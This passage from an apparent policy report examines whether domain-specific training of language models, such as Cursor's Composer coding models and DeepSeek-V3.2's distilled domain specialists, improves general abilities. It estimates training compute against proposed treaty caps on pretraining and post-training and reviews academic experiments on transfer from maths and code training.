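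These estimates could be wrong in several ways. "About a quarter" could mean 20 to 30 per cent, which alone puts Composer 2 between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10²⁵. If Robinson counted only Moonshot's work on K2.5 and not the earlier work on K2, the figure falls to 9 × 10²⁴. The base total omits Moonshot's own post-training, and including it would raise the estimates. Cursor hasn't said whether its share includes generating rollouts, which Cassano estimated takes about a third as much compute as training on them when the chips run at full efficiency.

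There is also reason to think the main estimate is too high. By the same formula, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough to train the model on about 92 trillion tokens, six times as many as were used to train Kimi K2. Even if Cursor's continued pretraining had matched Kimi K2's 15 trillion tokens, it would account for only a sixth of the compute, and reinforcement learning would have to account for nearly all the rest. The formula leaves out some of the extra compute needed to process long sessions, so the real number of tokens was probably smaller. Cursor may also have measured compute in chip-hours or money, in which case the FLOP count could be quite different.

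The draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP would have ruled out Composer 2 even if the estimate is ten times too high. Under a cumulative ban at 10²⁵ FLOP, Cursor could have added only about 4 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of what it seems to have used, because Kimi K2.5 was already at 5.9 × 10²⁴. Composer 2 would have been legal under that rule if the estimate is more than about four times too high. A pretraining-only halt would have allowed it regardless of compute, unless the regulator counted training on that much code as pretraining.

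Cursor's shares also imply that Composer 2.5 took a little under twice as much further training as Composer 2. The gains of 6 to 11 points with that increase suggest that Cursor still had room to improve this base model, although better methods explain some of the gain.

### No published tests outside coding

Neither the technical report nor Cursor's announcements of Composer 2 and 2.5 include a test outside software work. The report also mentions checks on how the models handle ambiguous requests, instructions and interruptions, but only in coding sessions. These results don't show whether Composer became better or worse at law, medicine or general science.

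Cursor seems to have been willing to accept some loss of general skills. Cassano compared a model to a storage drive with limited space and said the aim was to devote all of that space to software engineering inside Cursor. This is a reason to expect some general skills to decline, but it describes the strategy and does not measure its effects.

There are weak hints in the other direction. Terminal-Bench includes some abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, and Composer 2 clearly improved on the test as a whole, but Cursor gives no separate score for the puzzles. Moonshot reported a more direct case of transfer between kinds of task in Kimi K2.5. After reinforcement learning on tasks that involved images, the model's scores on three text-only tests rose by about 2 points each, including from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Moonshot did not test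 whether reinforcement learning on code also improves performance on other tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5* lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as the replacement for K2.5. If K2.6 and Composer 2.5 started from the same weights, comparing them in many fields would help show what Cursor gave up by specialising. Cursor instead compared Composer 2.5 with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2, and only on coding.

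General and specialist retraining can be similar in scale. Moonshot had earlier updated K2 to K2.5 by training it on as many tokens as in its original training. Moonshot called this "joint pre-training", and a halt on pretraining would presumably forbid it. According to Cassano, Cursor's training on code came close to the same scale, but Cursor calls it continued pretraining.

### Why Cursor went back to pretraining

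When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch instead of retraining an open-weight one. It was working with Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and using ten times the total compute. SpaceXAI later acquired Cursor (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the Cursor product was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

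Its staff gave several reasons for the change. Cassano said Cursor had started from an open model because that was the fastest way to get something useful to customers, and he hoped later versions would be built on Cursor's own base model. In a 2026 talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Robinson gave the remaining weaknesses in Composer's behaviour as a reason to pretrain a bigger model on data from beyond coding. The partnership also gave Cursor access to far more chips than it had before, through SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre.

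The first joint release was Grok 4.5, in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* calls it the first model the company had built for more than software engineering. Its training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, but the developers deliberately made the mixture broader than Composer 2.5's, adding science problems, research papers and other professional work. To make a more general model, Cursor changed the training data as well as the base model, rather than relying on coding practice to carry over to other fields.

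The later Grok 4.7 combined a new, larger base model with a longer reinforcement learning run. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports gains over Grok 4.6 in coding and other areas, including a rise from 48.5 to 56.7 per cent on a clinical reasoning test and from 15.8 to 19.6 per cent on a legal work test. Since the base and the later training changed together, these scores don't show how much either contributed. Although Cursor had returned to pretraining, it said it would also keep releasing smaller models of Composer's size.

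## DeepSeek-V3.2: separate domain specialists combined into one general model

DeepSeek used specialisation to build a general model, whereas Cursor trained one model on one field and accepted that other skills might weaken. DeepSeek trained separate copies of one base model in different fields, then trained a single model on the copies' outputs.

This method can improve a model in many fields even if training in one field does nothing for the others. Suppose a developer trains eight copies of a model, each in a different field, and each copy gains 10 points in its own field and none in the other seven. Each copy's average over the eight fields rises by only 1.25 points. A single model that learned from all eight copies and kept every gain would rise by 10 points on average. An inspector who tested each copy outside its own field would find no improvement, even though the developer could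 use the copies to train a much better general model.

### How DeepSeek built V3.2

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and described its training in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). After some continued pretraining, the procedure went as follows:

1. DeepSeek took one base checkpoint, a saved set of weights, as the starting point for every specialist.
2. It trained each specialist in one domain with large-scale reinforcement learning. Six domains were mathematics, programming, general logical reasoning, agentic coding, agentic search and general agentic tasks ("agentic" means that the model works through many steps with tools). DeepSeek also covered writing and general question answering.
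3. The specialists generated example answers in their own domains.
4. DeepSeek trained one general model on all of these examples. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.
5. It gave the general model thousands of steps of further reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek mixed them because a model trained on one after another tends to forget the earlier ones.

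Skipping the specialists and running reinforcement learning on every domain from the start is hard to get right. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes trying to balance several domains in one run, finding it difficult to do well in all of them, and training specialists instead.

For the general agentic tasks, DeepSeek had to create problems with checkable answers. An AI agent gathered data, wrote tools for looking it up, and then wrote a task together with a program to check the solution. One task asks for a three-day trip that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and whose spending limits depend on the price of the hotel. Such a plan is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept the 4,417 tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

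These extra tasks seem to have been necessary. When DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on them alone, the model improved on three tests of general tool use. An earlier version, V3.2-Exp, was trained only in search and coding environments and showed no improvement on those tests. Other developers may not see the same lack of transfer, since Xiaomi reported wider benefits from training its own model on coding.

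DeepSeek reports that the general model was "only marginally below" the specialists after distillation, and that the mixed reinforcement learning then closed the gap. It published no figures for this, which makes the claim hard to assess domain by domain. The closest comparison is with V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that DeepSeek trained only on reasoning, with a weaker penalty for long answers. Speciale scored 99.2 per cent on the February 2025 HMMT maths contest, compared with 92.5 per cent for V3.2, but it used 27,000 tokens per answer instead of 19,000. Longer thinking may explain much of the difference in scores.

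### Gains on the V3 base

DeepSeek pretrained the original V3 in 2024. R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, uses the V3 base. According to DeepSeek's model card, V3.1 came from training the same base on about 840 billion more tokens, and V3.2 added another 944 billion. The scores below are percentages from DeepSeek's own tests.

| Test | R1-0528 | V3.1 | V3.2-Exp | V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
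| HMMT 2025 (maths contest) | 79.4 | 84.2 | 83.6 | 92.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (software repair) | 30.5 | 54.5 | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 8.9 | 30.0 | 40.1 | 51.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 17.7 | 15.9 | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic exam) | 85.0 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

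The most useful comparison is between V3.2-Exp and V3.2, because they have the same architecture and apparently the same base model. V3.2 scored 12 points higher than V3.2-Exp on software repair, 11 higher on web research and 9 higher on the maths contest.

The 944 billion tokens of continued pretraining probably explain little of this. They were meant to teach the model to handle long texts with less compute. To isolate the effect, DeepSeek matched V3.2-Exp's training to that of the last V3.1 version, and the two scored about the same. Most of the later gain therefore probably came from post-training. On MMLU-Pro, however, all four models scored within 0.2 points of each other, even though Gemini 3.0 Pro's score of 90.1 shows that higher scores were possible.

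DeepSeek spent far more on post-training than it had for the original V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training, or about 0.2 per cent. For V3.2, DeepSeek puts post-training at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. V3 has 37 billion active weights and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

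Ten per cent of that is 3.3 × 10²³. The true figure could be lower if DeepSeek measured compute in chip-hours, since chips usually do less arithmetic per hour when generating rollouts than in pretraining.

### Several teachers grading one student

In the distillation step for V3.2, the general model imitated finished answers that the specialists had written. Xiaomi used a different method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 15 billion active weights. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes specialist teachers for search, coding, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The student writes its own answer to a question, and the teacher for that domain grades every token:

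score = log (teacher's probability for the token ÷ student's probability for it)

If the student gave a token a probability of 20 per cent and the teacher would have given it 60 per cent, the score is log 3, about 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher would have given it 5 per cent, the score is about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward gives one score for a whole answer, so scoring each token shows much more precisely where the student went wrong. Xiaomi also adds the ordinary reward for a correct result, so the student can outperform its teachers.

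| Test (per cent) | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
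| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

On the last two tests, no specialist beat the student's own starting version, so that version counts as the best teacher. The student beat the best teacher on eight of the twelve tests Xiaomi reports. It kept nearly all the gains in maths, coding and tool use, but only about a third of the gain in web research, and its creative writing got worse. Combining specialists therefore works well, but not as neatly as in the eight-copy example.

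In its next model, DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage with this kind of grading, using more than ten teachers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists two models from other developers that combined specialists in a similar way, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

A student that learns only from its teachers might stop at their level. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested this with four specialists made from a 4-billion-weight model. With standard grading, the student quickly approached the specialists' average score and then levelled off. With a modified method that also used task rewards, it beat every specialist at that specialist's own task and finished 14 points above their average. The method is meant for students stronger than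 their teachers, so some of that margin may reflect a better student.

Xiaomi also proposes repeating the process, using the combined student as the starting point for new specialists, which then teach the next student. No round requires new pretraining, so a developer could keep doing this throughout a halt that covered only pretraining. Xiaomi left scaling up this cycle to future work, and it is unclear how many rounds would continue to improve the model.

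### Which rules would catch the combining step

A developer could truthfully describe each specialist run as work on maths, coding or search. The combining step is general training in any ordinary sense, since its data covers every domain and its purpose is to produce a model that is good at all of them. An exception for domain training should not cover that step. But if the exception covered the specialist runs, the developer could do most of the expensive work before reaching the forbidden step.

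A halt on pretraining alone would allow the combining step, but it might have blocked the earlier preparation of the base, depending on how that training was labeled. DeepSeek describes the 840 billion extra tokens as "long context extension" in V3.1's model card and as "continued pretraining" in its release note. Blocking the later 944 billion tokens would have made long tasks more expensive, but DeepSeek could still have trained specialists from the V3.1 base.

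A limit on cumulative training compute would count the compute used to combine the specialists, but often wouldn't prevent combining them. V3.2's original pretraining, two rounds of continued pretraining and post-training total roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the base model were already over the limit, the rule would prohibit both training the specialists and combining them. If the base model were just under it, the result could depend on whether the law adds the specialists' compute to the combined model's total.

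The 10²³ FLOP post-training cap would stop V3.2 if it applied to the total for all the runs, which was 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the cap. A cap on each run might not. DeepSeek has not published how it divided the compute, but an equal split among eight specialists and the general model would have given each 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the cap.

The combining step can be cheap on its own. Grading by a teacher takes about 10 FLOP per active weight for each token, the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, with the teacher in place of the reference model. The team that built *Motif 3* (2026) combined seven specialists and updated the student on 512 attempts at a time. With an assumed 1,000 updates and 20,000 tokens per attempt, a student of V3.2's size would process about 10 billion tokens:

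10 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is under 4 per cent of the cap. A cap would have to include the compute used to train the teachers to catch the combining step reliably.

Regulating the method by name would also be difficult. Xiaomi treats teacher grading as a form of reinforcement learning, but the Motif 3 team switched off all task rewards while combining its specialists. A rule that defined reinforcement learning as training on task scores would not cover that run.

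### Tasks without checkable answers, and missing knowledge

Tests can't check writing or general advice, so DeepSeek used an AI judge for such tasks in V3.2, with separate criteria for each prompt. For V4, the model being trained is also the judge, and DeepSeek trains it to judge better. Xiaomi used an AI judge for helpfulness and safety. AI judges let developers train specialists in more fields, but the judges' errors carry over into what the model learns.

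There is little published evidence of how well this works. DeepSeek's main results for V3.2 include no writing test, even though writing was one of its domains. MiMo-V2-Flash got worse at creative writing, possibly because Xiaomi had no writing specialist, a gap that would be fairly easy to fix. For the later MiMo-V2.5, Xiaomi added a frozen copy of the student to the teachers to limit unwanted drift (*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, 2026).

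A more basic limit is that the specialists can pass on only facts that came from their shared base model or their own training. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 had less world knowledge than leading closed models, attributed this to its smaller total training compute, and planned to fix it with more pretraining.

A new base model can be much better at answering factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the V3.2 base model scored 28.3 per cent and the V4-Pro base model scored 55.2 per cent. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash was trained on almost as much text but has only 284 billion weights, fewer than half as many as V3.2, and its base model scored 30.1 per cent. The size of the network therefore seems to matter a great deal, and the fine-tuning described here does not change it.

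Search tools can make up for part of this. In Xiaomi's tests, the V3.2-Exp base answered 27 per cent of the original SimpleQA questions from memory. With search, DeepSeek's finished V3.2-Exp answered 97 per cent. Search also raised V3.2's score on Humanity's Last Exam, which has much harder questions, from 25.1 to 40.8 per cent. During a halt, developers could train a search specialist and combine it with the others. A base with limited knowledge would then hold them back less than its scores without search suggest.

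## Experiments on whether training in maths or code improves other abilities

Company reports rarely show whether training a model in one field helps it in others, because companies change so much else at the same time. Research groups have run better-controlled experiments on small open models, training a copy of a model on one subject and testing it on others.

In these experiments, reinforcement learning on maths often improves scores in code and science, does little for law or medicine, and sometimes makes a model worse at following instructions or using tools. Some of the apparent transfer occurs only because the model learns to give its answer in the format the test expects.

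### The same maths problems, taught in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights that has had no training to act as an assistant. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning on about 47,000 maths problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained another with supervised fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The scores below are percentages.

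| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths contest) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (maths contest) | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
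| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both taught the model a lot of maths. Reinforcement learning also improved its results on every test outside maths, while supervised fine-tuning improved its science and planning but made it worse on the other non-maths tests.

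The team summarises such results with a transferability index:

- relative gain on a test = (new score − old score) ÷ old score
- index = 100 × average relative gain on a group of other tests ÷ average relative gain on the maths tests

The last four tests in the table need little reasoning. On one of them, CoQA, the reinforcement learning model's score rises from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 1.82. Its relative gains on MC-TACO, IFEval and HaluEval are 0.093, 0.012 and 0.140, so its average gain on the four tests is 0.516. Its average gain on the four maths tests is 1.759, so its index is 100 × 0.516 ÷ 1.759 = 29.3. The supervised model's index is −41.2.

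An index built on relative gains is very sensitive to low starting scores. In this example, CoQA accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, and without it the index drops from 29 to about 5. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on maths did not harm everyday language skills, but much weaker evidence that it improved them.

Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for existing public models. On the tests that need little reasoning, it was negative for all nine models trained with supervised fine-tuning and positive for five of the six trained with reinforcement learning. However, all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, whereas seven of the nine supervised models started from versions that had already been trained to follow instructions and so had more ability to lose. This makes the comparison less convincing than the matched one on a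 single base model.

### Which subjects help which

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared training in six subjects: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, reading tables, and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). They trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject, then tested every copy on all six.

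Scores in maths, code and science rose after training on almost any of the subjects, but scores in logic, simulation and tables hardly rose unless the model had trained on that same subject. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had already seen a lot of maths, code and science in pretraining, so any reasoning practice helped them use what they had learned. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pretraining data.

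The gains also depended on the difficulty of the test. Training in other subjects readily raised scores on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It raised scores much less on AIME and LiveCodeBench, which are harder tests of maths and programming, and almost not at all on the hardest tests, such as the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. If this also holds for larger models, a developer limited to one subject would struggle to improve a model on the most difficult tasks in other subjects.

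Training on harder maths problems can reduce transfer to other abilities. When the team removed the easier maths problems from the training data, the 7-billion-weight model scored 6 points higher on AIME 2024 than with the full mixture, but 9 points lower on HumanEval. The effect on harder tests outside maths was smaller and mixed. LiveCodeBench scores barely changed, and scores on one of the table tests improved.

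*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. It first compared 18 public models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the training raised the models' scores by 2.9 points in the subjects they were trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points in other subjects. Models trained on maths, code or both gained 11 points in maths and 6 in code, but lost 0.3 points on a group of tests in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

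Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems. The copy trained on maths improved in maths and code, but both it and the copy trained on code got worse on the law, finance and medicine group. Their explanation is that proofs and programs both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require weighing conflicting statements in a long document.

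The copy that trained on questions from many non-technical subjects got better at maths but worse at the group of tests its training should have helped. Hu and colleagues argue that law, finance and medicine have too little in common for practice in one to help another. The training questions may also have been a poor match for the tests.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a later study, found a similar asymmetry. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the replies, improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but rewarding answers that a program could check gave limited gains on open-ended requests. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, but the result suggests a problem for a halt that exempts training by subject, because a run meant to improve conversation could also raise technical ability.

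### Why the studies disagree

The choice of starting model can reverse a result. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B with the same reinforcement learning on 12,000 coding problems. The base version had only been pretrained, while the instruct version had also been trained to respond to requests.

| Test (per cent) | Base version | Base version after code training | Instruct version | Instruct version after code training |
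|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Countdown (arithmetic game) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Zebra (logic puzzle) | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

The base version got worse on four of the five tests and the instruct version got better on four, although each AIME change was a single problem. Li and colleagues examined the base version's outputs and concluded that code training had made their format rigid, so the scoring program could not always find the answer to a maths problem. The base version may therefore have lost less mathematical ability than its scores suggest.

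Format probably also explains the base version's huge gain on Zebra. Code training raised its score to about the level the instruct version had reached without code training, but barely improved the instruct version. If the models had learned the logic from code training, both versions should have improved.

Maths training gave similarly confusing results for coding. After training on 10,000 maths problems, the base version's average on two sets of short programming tasks fell from 67.5 to 60.6 per cent, and Li and colleagues concluded that maths hinders coding. But its HumanEval score rose by 12 points while its score on the other set, MBPP, fell by 26. A general loss of programming skill should have lowered both. Training on Countdown alone cut the average to 29.6 per cent. The instruct version lost between 2 and 7 points, so the training did some harm to coding even in a model that could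 already present an answer properly.

The puzzle results are somewhat better evidence of a shared skill. After the same training on maths problems, both versions improved on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which involve working out who is lying. The base version's score rose from 17.9 to 26.7 per cent and the instruct version's from 10.1 to 25.0 per cent.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) suggests how large the effect of answer format can be. A model that scored 13 per cent on MATH-500 reached 55 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on a different task, finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. The paper attributes the low starting score largely to answers in the wrong format, which the fine-tuning corrected. Reinforcement learning then added another 10 points, which are more likely to reflect better mathematics.

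The same problem affects Huan and colleagues' most dramatic result, the rise from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent on the planning test. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would normally score higher than 10.7. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same base model scored 54.3 before maths training and 66.1 after it. Most of the original 55-point gain therefore seems to come from format or scoring, and perhaps 12 points are real improvement.

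This may also explain why Hu and colleagues saw so little transfer. Their 1.5-billion-weight model had already been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, so it could reason at length and present an answer, and had fewer easy gains left to make. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths instead, its scores outside maths rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. Frontier models have also had extensive post-training, so in this respect they resemble Hu's 1.5-billion-weight model more than Huan's starting model, and they cannot make large gains by learning to answer properly.

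Learning the answer format cannot explain every difference. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained until scores levelled off, well after a model learns the format, and still found that training in other subjects improved performance in maths, code and science.

Studies disagree on how model size affects transfer. Hu and colleagues found that, as models grew, gains in the training subject increased faster than gains elsewhere. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found slightly more transfer in the larger of two models in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*. They trained the models only on maths but let them write and run Python code. On three broader tests, the model with 7 billion weights averaged 8.5 points higher than the standard instruct model of the same size working without code, and the model with 32 billion weights averaged 10.2 points higher. On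 GPQA, the differences were 3 and 8 points.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models learned when and how to use a tool, which is useful in chemistry as well as maths. Giving the instruct models the tool without the training made their scores worse, so the training mattered. Training labelled "maths" can therefore be training in a much more general skill.

### Why reinforcement learning erases less than imitation

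A model can solve a new task in many ways, some of which require much bigger changes to its behaviour than others. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, because it strengthens answers that the model itself produced. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from another source, and copying them may require large changes even when the model already had a good answer.

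They measure the change with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. It is zero if the models behave identically and grows as they diverge. It equals the sum, over all possible answers, of the old probability times the logarithm of old probability ÷ new probability.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the base model gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and a wrong answer 10 per cent (these numbers are invented). Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers, and might shift these rates to 66, 33 and 1 per cent. Training on the answers of a teacher who always writes B might shift them to 1, 98 and 1 per cent. Both trained models are right 99 per cent of the time, but the KL divergence from the base model is about 0.14 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

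Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested them on old skills such as general knowledge, common sense, coding and following instructions. Among copies that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept their old skills almost intact, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning lost a good deal. The difference was largest in the copies trained on maths.

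To find the cause, they moved to a much smaller network that had first learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Training on arbitrary correct labels made the network forget more about clothing than reinforcement learning did. But when they calculated which correct labels were closest to the network's existing behaviour and trained it to imitate those, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

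So the forgetting depended on how far the training examples pulled the network from its earlier behaviour, not on imitation itself. In the small network, KL divergence on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, regardless of method. In the language models it explained 71 per cent, which is still a strong relationship, but other causes may also have contributed.

The team also tested a rival explanation, that reinforcement learning protects old skills because it discourages wrong answers as well as encouraging right ones. A version trained only on the model's own correct answers also stayed close to the base model, which suggests that the protection comes mainly from training on the model's own outputs. Xiaomi's method of combining specialists does this too, since the teachers grade answers that the student wrote.

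Huan and colleagues' results fit this account. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning on maths had noticeably changed the model's preference for only 14 tokens in the reply. Supervised fine-tuning had changed it for 158, many of them words like "Hmm" and "Wait" from the long maths solutions the model was trained to copy.

Some of the damage from supervised fine-tuning may be easy to repair. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned to imitate long maths solutions scored zero on HaluEval and on a set of science questions. A model that had lost its knowledge would still guess some answers correctly, so the zeros suggest that these models failed to give usable answers. A regulator who saw such scores should not assume that the model had become less capable.

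### Newer experiments and longer tasks

Reinforcement learning looks less reliable in the 2026 studies than it did in the early results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on Huan's maths problems and tested them on 14 sets of tasks outside maths. The Qwen model improved on eight and got worse on six. The Gemma model, which had already been trained to follow instructions, improved on only four.

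In the repeat run, Qwen's programming score rose by 6 points and its GPQA score by 5, compared with 11 and 15 in the original experiment. Its instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 59.6 and its tool-use score from 30.9 to 22.7, while Gemma's tool-use score rose from 43.3 to 52.6. The repeat run also produced smaller gains in maths, which may account for some of the weaker transfer. Supervised fine-tuning still did more damage, lowering Gemma's score on all 14 tests.

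According to Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the results are mixed because maths training makes a model use some problem-solving strategies more often and others less often. It should therefore help on tasks that need the more common strategies and hurt on tasks that need the rarer ones. This explanation fits the data, but nobody can yet use it to predict which tasks the training will harm.

The losses were more consistent on tasks that take many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights in one simulated environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop, a household, a science laboratory and a box-pushing puzzle. Performance fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. For example, training in the shop cut the success rate on household chores from 25.8 to 10.8 per cent.

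Developers can limit this damage. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the model saw in the shop, and its success rate on household chores after training was 17.8 per cent instead of 10.8. They also showed the model examples from the shop, household and laboratory before reinforcement learning. Training on the box puzzle then lowered the shop score from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent, compared with a fall from 34.4 to 15.0 without those examples. But the examples left out the box puzzle, and later training on other tasks lowered its score more than it did without them.

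*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the design of the training matters as much as the subject. Maths training that taught a model to look up and apply information raised its score on a multi-step search test by 1.7 points, while maths training with fixed reference material lowered the score.

Results at a somewhat larger scale are more encouraging for transfer, though the gains are small. *ROSS* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on selected parts of the model's own earlier attempts. The model has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. Training on maths improved every coding and instruction-following score measured. Training on code raised the average of three maths contests from 74.2 to 75.0 per cent. Tool use over several turns improved by 1.5 points after maths training and 3.1 after code training. Each model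 had already received reinforcement learning in its subject, so these figures measure only what the extra round added.

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 35 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5, the base for Cursor's Composer 2, has just over a trillion. The training runs were small as well. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning used 140 rounds of 512 problems, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of about 16,000 tokens per attempt. Even if every attempt had reached the limit, that is about 19 billion tokens. They used no reference model, so each token took about 8 FLOP per weight:

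8 × (14 × 10⁹) × (19 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the draft treaty's 10²³ cap on post-training, so the cap would easily permit this kind of experiment. It is also thousands of times less than the estimate for Composer 2, and it isn't safe to assume the results would hold for a run of that size. Cheng, Huang and colleagues used the first 200 rounds of their training to predict scores at nearly twice the compute. The predictions worked well for maths but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

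## Medical and scientific fine-tuning: how much it adds and to what

The experiments above mostly trained models on maths or code and used medicine only as a test. But medicine and laboratory science are the fields a halt is most likely to exempt, so its drafters need to know how training in them changes a model.

### Minerva and the early medical models

Google's Minerva is the best-known early case. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) describes how Google continued training its general PaLM models on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages, with 5 per cent general text mixed in. The largest model, with 540 billion weights, trained on 26 billion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The 62-billion-weight version trained on 109 billion tokens.

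| Test (per cent) | PaLM 62B | Minerva 62B | PaLM 540B | Minerva 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school maths problems) | 4.4 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 33.6 |
| Undergraduate science and engineering problems | 5.9 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 17.6 |
| GSM8k (maths word problems) | 33.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Multiple-choice science and maths exams | 39.1 | 53.9 | 58.7 | 63.9 |

On the last two tests the largest model gained much less, either because it started from higher scores or because it trained on a quarter as many tokens. All four tests are in subjects the training covered, so they don't measure whether it helped with law or history. Davidson and colleagues judged that Minerva gained far more in maths than in broader science.

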